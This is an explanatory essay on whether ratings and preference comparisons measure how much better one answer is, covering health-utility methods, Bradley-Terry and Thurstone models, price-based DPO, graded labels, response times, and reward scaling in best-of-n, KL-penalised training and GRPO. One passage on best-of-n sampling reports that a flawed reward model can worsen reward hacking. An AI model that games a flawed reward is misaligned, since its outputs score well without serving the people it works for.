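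Loss aversion means a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Compared with living in pain, the gamble offers a gain of 0.4 if it succeeds and a loss of 0.6 if the patient dies. If losses count double, the patient is indifferent when 0.4p = 2 × 0.6 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.75.

In the time trade-off, the same patient gains 0.4 for each of t healthy years but loses 10 − t years that were worth 0.6 each. If losses count double, 0.4t = 2 × 0.6 × (10 − t), so t is 7.5 and the value is again 0.75. In this simple model, loss aversion makes both methods' estimates too high by the same amount, so agreement between them does not show that either is correct.

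Someone who cares less about distant years will give up more of them in a time trade-off, which lowers the value calculated for a health state. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, nevertheless describe concerns that the method's values are too high overall. They interviewed 150 members of the public about six health states, measured how each person weighed losses and later years, and corrected that person's values for both.

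In the earlier *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured three health states by both standard gamble and time trade-off, and the values differed significantly. After they corrected for loss aversion, probability weighting and the changing value of extra years of life, the differences were no longer significant for any of the states. This is good evidence that the two methods disagree because of distortions that researchers can measure. But the study covered only three states, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two values are equal. The corrections also require much more information about each person than a single conversion curve does.

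In most willingness-to-pay surveys nobody has to pay, and people often state a higher price than they pay when the money is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias. If everyone overstated every price by half, the ratios between prices would still be right. But if people exaggerate more about unfamiliar or admirable things than about heartburn pills, the ratios are wrong too. Loss aversion can also give the same benefit two prices, because people often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it.

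### Does a gamble measure welfare or attitudes to risk?

Even if a patient weighs probabilities and losses perfectly and is indifferent at 80%, it is unclear what the 0.8 measures. The patient may find back pain only slightly worse than full health, or may find it a good deal worse but dislike putting a tolerable life at risk.

In a 1954 article, Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that economists used "utility" for two different concepts. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons meant an amount of satisfaction, which they used to explain choices without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their utility from choices between gambles.

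The point matters most in a dispute about the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the overall good is a sum of individual utilities. Even setting aside how to compare different people's utilities, the argument supports utilitarianism only if those utilities measure welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that they may not, because the utilities that help to predict choices under risk need not be what someone means by welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen was only disguising utilitarian calculations in different words, and called this a "camouflage operation".

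Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the welfare and utility scales may put outcomes in the same order but differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For example, suppose full health has a welfare of 1 and death has a welfare of 0. The patient's back pain, which has a utility of 0.8, then has a welfare of 0.8 if utility equals welfare, 0.64 if utility is the square root of welfare, and about 0.89 if utility is the square of welfare. The patient makes the same choices between gambles in all three cases.

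Harsanyi needs Bernoulli's hypothesis to rule out the second and third cases. The hypothesis is that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. A moderate amount of welfare for certain would then be as good as a coin toss between double that amount and none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, acknowledge that this is implausible at first sight, since a sensible person might well prefer the certain amount.

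The economist John Weymark developed Sen's objection mathematically. If expected utility ranks gambles correctly and all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the square of expected utility also ranks them correctly. Back pain, with a utility of 0.8, gets 0.64 after squaring, and so does a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. But the squared value of a gamble is no longer the average of the squared values of its outcomes.

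Broome and Mathias Risse answered that expected utility theory contains more than a ranking. It also includes an operation that mixes two outcomes with given probabilities to make a new gamble. If the number for a mixture has to be the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its parts, squared utilities fail this requirement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that he and Sen had ignored this operation but finds no compelling reason to treat the numbers that meet the requirement as the correct ones. One could represent a mixture by averaging the square roots of the squared utilities and squaring the result, which would fit the choices equally well. Similarly, a scientist can represent laying rods end to end by multiplication instead of addition.

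Sen's position also rests on an assumption, because utility can fail to match the size of gaps in welfare only if those gaps have definite sizes apart from any gamble. Greaves doubts that they do. If a mover asks whether a cube-shaped box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, there is no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" means twice the side, the face area or the volume. On Greaves's view, "well-being" was similarly indefinite before von Neumann and Morgenstern, so Harsanyi could use gambles to make it precise without contradicting its ordinary meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature, which people could only rank until they had good thermometers.

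Greaves considers other ways of fixing the size of the gaps, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states or measuring whatever in the brain underlies happiness. A physical measure might have convenient units but no connection with how much a change matters to the person, whereas gambles at least reflect evaluations.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) also try to rescue Harsanyi's conclusion. According to Greaves, they add a separate measure of welfare to the theory and then adopt axioms that force it to match utility. Greaves objects that the new measure is only mathematics until someone says what it measures.

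Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard ranking changes between outcomes as the most general way to quantify well-being, because it does not assume that years, people or separate goods add up. If a person's judgments about these changes passed the tests for ordering differences, they would give Sen's side a scale that does not depend on gambles. A researcher could then compare it with the scale derived from gambles. If the gain from B to A equals the gain from D to C, a coin toss between A and D should be exactly as good as one between B and C. If the person consistently prefers the second coin toss, their preferences between gambles depend on something besides the size of the gains. Harsanyi could still define welfare by gambles, but his measure would then differ from the person's own judgments of how much better one outcome is than another.

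### What this means for a rating from 1 to 10

A plain rating from 1 to 10 is closest to a visual analogue scale, which, as the Sri Lankan protocol notes, involves no trade-off. A rater who gives an answer a 7 does not accept a risk, give up any time or pay anything. The 7 is two-thirds of the way from 1 to 10, but nothing in the instructions implies that the rater would accept a two-thirds chance of the best answer in exchange. One rater might accept 50%, and another might insist on 90%. The ends of the scale are also vague, because one rater may think of a 1 as a useless answer and another as a dangerous one.

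A developer could test whether ratings match a rater's choices between gambles by picking one answer as an example of a 1, one of a 4 and one of a 10. A 4 is one-third of the way from 1 to 10, so if the points are equal steps in utility, the rater should be indifferent between the 4 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of the 10 and a two-thirds chance of the 1. If the rater is indifferent only when the chance of the 10 is 60%, the 4 has a utility of 0.6, on a scale where the 1 has a utility of 0 and the 10 has a utility of 1. The three steps from 1 to 4 then cover more utility than the six steps from 4 to 10.

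Gambles suit some decisions even if they don't measure welfare. In the relabelling example, model A's answers scored 3, 3 and 3, while model B's scored 1, 4 and 5. For a user who will ask one of the three prompts at random, model A offers a certain 3 and model B offers equal chances of a 1, a 4 and a 5. Suppose a 1 has a utility of 0 and a 5 has a utility of 1, and the user's answers to standard gambles put a 3 at 0.8 and a 4 at 0.9. Model A then has an expected utility of 0.8, and model B has (0 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or about 0.63. The user should choose model A, although model B has the higher mean rating. The user's caution belongs in this calculation because the user faces an actual risk.

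Someone who sends model B thousands of prompts will almost certainly get many bad answers along with many good ones, so their attitude to risk on a single answer may be a poor guide. A better question is how many answers rated 4 or 5 would make up for each answer rated 1.

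## Can comparisons alone show how much better one answer is?

Questions about gambles, shortened lives and prices all require people to give more than a preference between two things. Reward models learn mostly from plain comparisons, so the size of a difference has to be inferred from how consistently people choose. If raters prefer A to B 99 times out of 100 but prefer A to C only 60 times, it is natural to infer that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between A and C. Two statistical models turn this idea into a formula.

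### From choice rates to distances

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the older one in 1927. It assumes that an answer makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it. The impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the answer's true quality, and the person picks whichever answer makes the better impression. In the simplest version, the impressions of all answers vary independently and by the same amount. The difference between the impressions of A and B then also follows a bell curve, centred on d, the true difference in quality. With the standard deviation of that curve as the unit,

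probability of choosing A = Φ(d),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. Anyone who knows the probability can work backwards to d.

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead, which looks similar but has fatter tails:

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Solving for d gives the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and d is ln 3, or about 1.10.

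| A's choice rate | Odds | Bradley-Terry distance | Thurstone distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The two columns have different units, so only ratios within a column are comparable. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99% win rate implies a gap between answers 4.2 times as large as a 75% win rate does, compared with about 3.5 times under Thurstone. The choices are the same in both columns, but the gaps differ because the models assume different noise.

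More data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Under Bradley-Terry, as Suppes and Zinnes explain, odds must multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 91.1%. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C before the gap between the two predictions was twice the sampling error.

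Even if the model fit the choices perfectly, they would not determine the spacing between scores. Bradley-Terry can also be written with a positive score v for each answer, making the probability of choosing A over B equal to v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). The three answers then get scores of 9, 3 and 1 instead of 2.20, 1.10 and 0. B is much closer to C on the new scale but halfway between A and C on the old one, although both scales predict the same choices. Suppes and Zinnes give six such formulas, which produce ratio scales, interval scales and other types from the same data. They conclude that the only objective reason to prefer one is ease of computation.

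Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, showed how to get an interval scale without assuming a particular noise curve. One condition is that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. Another is that there are enough answers to produce every intermediate choice rate. The answers can then be given utilities such that the more often one answer beats another, the larger the difference between their utilities. The theorem resembles the one about ordering differences, but it uses choice rates instead of a person's judgments about which gain is bigger, so it suits economists who distrust introspection.

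To use Debreu's approach, a researcher would find a chain of answers in which each beats the next 75% of the time, treat every link as one unit, and count the links between two answers when one beats the other 99% of the time. The researcher could then measure the noise curve instead of assuming it. But this requires many repeated comparisons, and it still assumes that equal choice rates mean equal differences in value. Fechner made much the same assumption about just noticeable differences.

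### When nearly everyone agrees

That assumption fails badly for some AI answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake in an answer, changing nothing else, to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would prefer the improved answer almost every time in both cases, so Bradley-Terry estimates that the two improvements are about equally large.

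Collecting more choices doesn't help much here. If all 200 raters prefer the corrected answer, the true rate could be anything above about 98.5%, so the Bradley-Terry distance could be anything above about 4.2. If the true rate is 99.9% for both improvements, measuring it precisely shows only that they are equally easy to recognise.

The spelling mistake can also break the multiplication of odds. Suppose raters split evenly between answer A and a differently written answer B, and A with a typo added still wins 49% of the time against B. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then beat its misspelt copy only 51% of the time, but side by side it wins 99%. More general versions of Thurstone's model can fit this pattern by allowing impressions of two nearly identical answers to rise and fall together, which makes a small difference easy to see. But then a high choice rate can come from a large difference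 or from a small one with little noise, and the rate alone can't distinguish them.

Preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so developers don't observe how often people choose one over the other. A reward model learns from similar pairs instead. The differences between its scores therefore depend on which pairs it treats as similar, as well as on the assumed noise.

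### Why wins on single prompts cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the consequences with three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style or spelling on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but its improvements total 0.4, compared with 100 for A.

Their theorem generalises this example. A developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the same four axioms as preferences between gambles. The data consist of any number of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and training can produce only certain models. Under these conditions, no algorithm using only such data can select the developer's most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

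The proof needs two models, M and N, and two prompts. M gives the better answer to prompt 1, N gives the better answer to prompt 2, and their answers are identical on every other prompt. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers M, while another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers N. The two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm must therefore select the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they like less.

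To avoid this, a developer needs to measure value in the same unit for every prompt, but the zero point can differ between prompts. Adding a constant to the value of every possible answer to one prompt doesn't change how the models compare, because every model has to answer that prompt. The developer has to decide whether improving a poem is worth more than improving medical advice, but not whether a good poem is worth more than good medical advice.

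The paper claims that ordinal feedback is insufficient, but the theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The developer's preference for M over N is also a comparison, and asking for it would settle the example. Comparisons could also show how much more the medical correction matters. One could ask whether the developer would rather correct the medical error or correct typos on 50 other prompts, and change the number until the developer has no preference. If that number is 400, the medical correction is worth 400 typo corrections, provided that the last typo matters as much as the first.

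The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often ordinary training selects the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training makes trade-offs between prompts. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error rose on 27% of the comparisons.

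### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters for their willingness to pay. Raters saw two answers at a time, chose the better one, and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments. The raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

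In one example with a high price, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another with a low price, 0.13, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

The researchers changed DPO to use these prices, instead of wins and losses, as the targets for differences between answers. Their first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which whole model they preferred. With so few prompts, ordinary DPO simply favours the model that wins on more of them, and the price-based version favours the model whose wins have the higher total price. In 401 cases, the price-based version favoured a model the rater preferred, or liked equally, 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

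The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the success rate was 91.7% for prices and 33.3% for win counts. These add up to more than 100% because both methods get credit when the rater has no preference, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, prices predicted the preferred model 32 times and win counts 4 times. This is fairly strong evidence that a rater's prices predict that rater's own trade-offs better than win counts do. The size of the effect is less certain, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several set-ups and expanded one that looked promising. A rater who had just priced three improvements could also have added up the prices before choosing a model.

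A second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model, whose scores served as the true values. The version of DPO trained on exact score differences achieved a 50% higher average score than the version trained only on which answer won, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the wins-only version did after 14,000. This shows how useful it would be to know exactly how much better one answer is, but real prices are much noisier.

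For the third experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the human prices and tested it on held-out comparisons.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Price-based DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rater's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the rater's price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by an AI judge's importance score | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the improvement was in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
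| Same, only where the improvement was in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the idea that prices direct training towards important improvements, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing would agree with the rater half the time, so neither model learned much about held-out preferences. The researchers report no margins of error. They also repeated the first three measures with different values of a setting that controls how close the trained model must stay to the original. With a low value, agreement was 50.0% for ordinary DPO and 65.0% for the price-based version, and with a high value it was 34.0% for both. Price-based training was never behind on these measures, but changing the setting had a far larger effect than the half-point difference in the table.

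### Are the prices amounts of value?

Nobody actually paid, so the prices may suffer from hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum reply that hypothetical and real payments usually differed little in earlier research. They also assume that every dollar has the same value to a rater, which is reasonable for prices of a few dollars but not for a correction that prevents a poisoning and might be worth thousands. Some entries in the dataset are not prices, because the researchers also asked raters to value improvements relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1, and they combined both kinds of answer.

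Before training, they divided each rater's values by the standard deviation of that rater's values, citing a theorem that multiplying all of one person's values by a constant leaves that person's preferences between models unchanged. The theorem holds for one person, but dividing five people's values by five different numbers changes how much each improvement counts relative to the others. If one rater considers every difference trivial and another considers some of them vital, rescaling gives their values the same spread. It also penalises a rater who happened to receive more prompts with dangerous answers, whose values would vary more for a good reason. No two raters priced the same training example, so we can't tell from the data whether high values came from generous raters or serious prompts. On a small separate set, the raters agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

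Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict Bradley-Terry, but this objection is much weaker than the typo example. They say the model implies that differences in value should follow a logistic distribution, whereas the prices cluster more tightly around the middle and have thinner tails. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, and implies nothing about how differences in quality are distributed across pairs. That distribution depends on which answers the researchers happened to collect, so it can't refute the model. For example, if the better answer in every pair were ahead by exactly 1.10, raters would choose it 75% of the time and Bradley-Terry would hold perfectly, even though the differences would all be the same size.

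They also report that price-based training predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This suggests that the prices aren't just noise. It is weaker evidence about Bradley-Terry, because only one of the two models was trained on prices.

### Graded comparisons

Graded comparisons, which many datasets already include, indicate strength of preference more simply. Even if everyone agrees about both improvements, raters can call a corrected typo "slightly better" and corrected medical advice "significantly better". These grades sort differences into only a few ordered classes, so many different spacings between answers would fit the same grades. The top class has no upper limit, so it may include both correcting a rude answer and correcting a lethal one.

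Developers have often assigned numbers to the preference labels by hand. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", so that stronger preferences required larger gaps in reward. A method from the HelpSteer2 project gives stronger preferences two or three times the weight in training. Both methods assume that the steps between labels are equal.

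In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. A reward model can then learn from the percentage directly. Their main assumption is that the labels are correct on average, even if individual raters are wrong.

In their experiments, a large reward model supplied the percentages, and the researchers converted these into labels with two, three or five levels. A small Llama model trained on two-level labels ranked 76.7% of answer pairs correctly on a separate benchmark, compared with 80.2% for three levels and 81.0% for five. Accuracy on data like the training data barely changed. Finer labels help when they are correct on average. The simulation ensured this by design, but people may not be able to judge whether 75% of others would choose an answer.

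These labels are defined by the share of people who agree, so they also do not measure how much is at stake. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, even though the difference matters little. In the five-level scheme, plain "better" stands for 100% agreement, which corresponds to an infinite Bradley-Terry distance.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data determine the spacing of the labels. Their reward model learns a score for each answer together with the thresholds that divide score differences into labels. If the thresholds were 0.5, 2 and 5, for example, a difference from 0.5 to 2 would get "slightly better", one from 2 to 5 would get "better", and one above 5 would get "significantly better". The model adds logistic noise to each difference before applying the thresholds, so for a true difference of 3,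 it would predict "better" 61% of the time, "slightly better" 19%, "significantly better" 12%, and a tie or a preference for the other answer 8%.

This removes the assumption that the labels are equally spaced, but it still assumes logistic noise and the same thresholds for all raters and prompts. The unit is also arbitrary. If every training example falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 improves the measured fit, so training can increase them without limit. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty for large thresholds, which is greatest for the outermost ones and so may affect their spacing as well as the unit.

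Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best method had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, and hand-set numbers or another variant scored highest in the other five. The method was better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, it chose the exact label, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. A reward model trained with Llama 2's margins, with thresholds fitted afterwards, scored 16.1% and 48.7%. On the newer HelpSteer3 data, their method scored about 55% and 85%.

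They also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.501, compared with 3.827 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They take this as a sign that their model's mistakes are less severe. But the two models use different units, and dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without changing which answer it prefers in any pair. The number of mistakes does not depend on the units, and their model made 282, compared with 433 for the Bradley-Terry model.

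In another test, the researchers moved every training label one level up or down at random, which destroyed much of the information about how much better one answer was. The average score on one benchmark was 84.6% with the altered labels and 84.3% with the originals. That benchmark checks only which answer gets the higher score, so a reward model can do well on it even if the gaps between its scores are wrong.

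### Response times

Raters may also reveal how strongly they prefer an answer by how quickly they choose it. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large body of psychological research in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk while a person compares two answers. The walk drifts towards the better answer at a rate v, which is the difference in utility. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with d = 2bv. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh(bv) is the difference between the probabilities of choosing A and B.

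Response times are most informative when one answer wins almost every comparison, because the choice rate then has little room to change. If a decision between two equally good answers takes 10 seconds on average, the model predicts an average of 4.3 seconds when A wins 99% of the time and 2.2 seconds when A wins 99.99% of the time. The choice rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the average time falls by about half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also reports that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

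In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply the model to anonymous raters with different preferences. They prove that choices and response times together can recover the average difference in utility, even if each rater makes only one choice. An estimate from choices alone can stay wrong however many raters take part. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. It relies on every rater having the same boundary. If boundaries differed, a cautious person who takes longer over every choice would seem to have weaker preferences.

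*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a rater's faster choices show stronger preferences, without specifying a formula that relates time to strength. It compares response times only within one rater's work. The reward model learns to put a larger gap between the scores of two answers when the rater chose between them faster. In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

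Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons of AI answers by 227 crowd workers, with four judging each pair. The workers also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, which may have hidden how long they spent on the choice itself. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference instead raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four workers raised it by 3.0 points.

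Agreement was the most useful signal in that experiment, but it is also the one that cannot distinguish a typo from a dangerous dose. Better timing data might not solve this problem. A rater can reject an answer with a misspelt word within a second, but may need minutes to check a plausible but dangerous recommendation. The drift-diffusion model would then assign the larger difference in utility to the typo.

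## Which uses of a reward depend on the size of its differences?

A reward model with the wrong gaps between its scores can still be useful if the developer needs only the order of the scores. The developer can check whether a particular use needs more than the order by applying the test for meaningful statements, which means replacing the scores with different numbers in the same order and seeing whether the result changes.

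### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the reward model's role here as reranking, since no training takes place. Changing the scores 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 10 leaves the winner the same, as does any other change that preserves the order of the scores, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt.

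The probability that a given answer scores highest among n samples also depends only on order. Suppose an answer scores higher than a share F of the answers the model might write to the same prompt. It wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability F^(n−1). If there are no ties, the winner of four samples scores higher than 80% of the model's possible answers on average, and the winner of nine scores higher than 90%. But a developer needs more than the order to choose n, because whether five more samples are worth generating depends on how much better the winning answer would be.

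The reward model still has to put the answers in the right order. The survey warns that if the model is flawed, picking the answer with the top score can make reward hacking worse, because this method selects answers that score well for bad reasons.

### Comparing models by their average reward

Suppose model M's responses to a prompt get a reward of 1 half the time and 3 half the time, while model N's always get 2. Both models average 2. Changing the 3 to a 10 or a 2.5 keeps the responses in the same order, but M's average rises above N's to 5.5 in the first case and falls below it to 1.75 in the second.

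Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly which relabellings are safe. Two reward functions r and r′ put all possible models in the same order if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and answer y, where a is a positive number. The constant b(x) can differ between prompts, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. If M leads by 1 on a poem and N leads by 2 on a medical question, tripling only the poem's rewards would put M ahead overall.

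The proof that nothing else works uses a model that behaves like M half the time and like N the other half. Its average reward is halfway between theirs under both reward functions. Any rule that converts old averages into new ones must therefore send halfway points to halfway points, and an increasing rule that always does this has a straight-line graph.

A developer who could build any model would need only rankings, because the best model would give the top-ranked answer to every prompt. The sizes of the differences between rewards matter when the developer can't build that model, for example because improving some answers makes others worse.

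### Tasks with several steps

Differences also matter when an agent cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. A coding agent might choose between a cautious fix worth 2 and a bold fix equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. The calculation is the same as for M and N, but even a perfect agent cannot avoid this randomness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude that error-free comparisons, which reveal only order, are not enough to find the best behaviour in such environments. If people make mistakes in the pattern that Bradley-Terry assumes, the sizes of the differences can be inferred from those mistakes.

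In a task with several steps, the agent usually gets a reward after each step and tries to maximise the total. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which behaviour is best. An agent that loses 1 point per step gets −3 for finishing in three steps and −5 for finishing in five. If every step earns 2 extra points, the totals become 3 and 5, and the agent should take the slower route.

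Potential shaping is a relabelling that avoids this problem. It assigns a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the agent's discount factor for one step of delay. When the discounted additions are summed over a whole route, everything cancels except the number for the starting situation. The total rewards of all routes from the same start therefore change by the same amount, just as the rewards of all answers to a prompt do when a constant is added to them.

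Some changes to a reward preserve the agent's behaviour only in the original environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, with rewards of 0 and 4. Changing both rewards to 2 leaves the average at 2, so the agent should behave as before. But if the agent moves to an environment where the first result happens 90% of the time, the action is worth 0.4 under the original rewards and still 2 under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that if data cannot distinguish such rewards, it may put no limit on the value of an action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment.

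### Training with a penalty for change

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The scores become less reliable as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give the standard solution. The best trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

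(starting probability) × exp(reward/β).

Suppose a starting model gives three answers equally often.

| Rewards | β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 101, 102, 103 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 1, 2, 10 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.95% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

Adding 100 to every reward has no effect, but relabelling the 3 as a 10 leaves the other two answers with almost no probability. Doubling the rewards also changes the result unless β doubles too. An interval scale allows any unit, but here the choice of unit matters because the penalty is measured in the same unit.

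Bradley-Terry scores already have a unit, since their differences are log odds. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and the starting model gives both equally often, the best model for β = 1 gives A three times as often as B. For β = 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049 to 1. Matrenok and colleagues say useful values of β are 0.1 or lower. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two scores changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7.

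If every gap is much larger than β, the top answer gets almost all the probability, and the exact spacing hardly matters for that prompt. With β = 0.1, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give the third answer more than 99.99% of the probability.

The size of the differences between scores also affects the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores. A reward model that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly can make training faster if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

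Part of the proof assumes a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the conclusion. In some experiments, training on a reward model with more variance led to better results than training on the true reward. Razin and colleagues first put the reward models on a common scale, so the effect did not come from the choice of unit.

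### Standardising rewards within a group

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

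| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1, 2, 10 | −0.83, −0.58, 1.41 |

GRPO discards differences in stakes between prompts, even if raters have scored them accurately. If correcting a typo is worth 1 and correcting a lethal dose is worth 100, both corrections produce the same training signal. But GRPO keeps the relative spacing of answers to the same prompt. When three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the middle answer has an advantage of zero. If the 3 becomes a 10, the middle answer's advantage becomes negative, and training makes that answer less likely.

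When a group has only two answers, the better one always gets 1 and the worse one −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that these values depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

For problems with right and wrong answers, the division changes how much each problem counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard problems get extra weight. Bay and Yearick calculate its size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). If k of G answers are correct, the problem's weight is √(k(G − k))/G with the division and k(G − k)/G² without it. In groups of eight, a problem with one correct answer gets 66% as much weight as a problem with four when the division is used, and 44% when it isn't.

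With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is each problem's success rate. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Problems with extreme success rates supplied 24.7% of the training signal with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, and 13.9% without it. A developer may want to emphasise hard problems, but the formula does so whether or not they matter more.

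### Should developers remove the division?

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation in a version called Dr. GRPO. They also removed a division by the length of the answer, so their results do not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

Whether to divide by the standard deviation matters more for graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in quality are much larger in the first group, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

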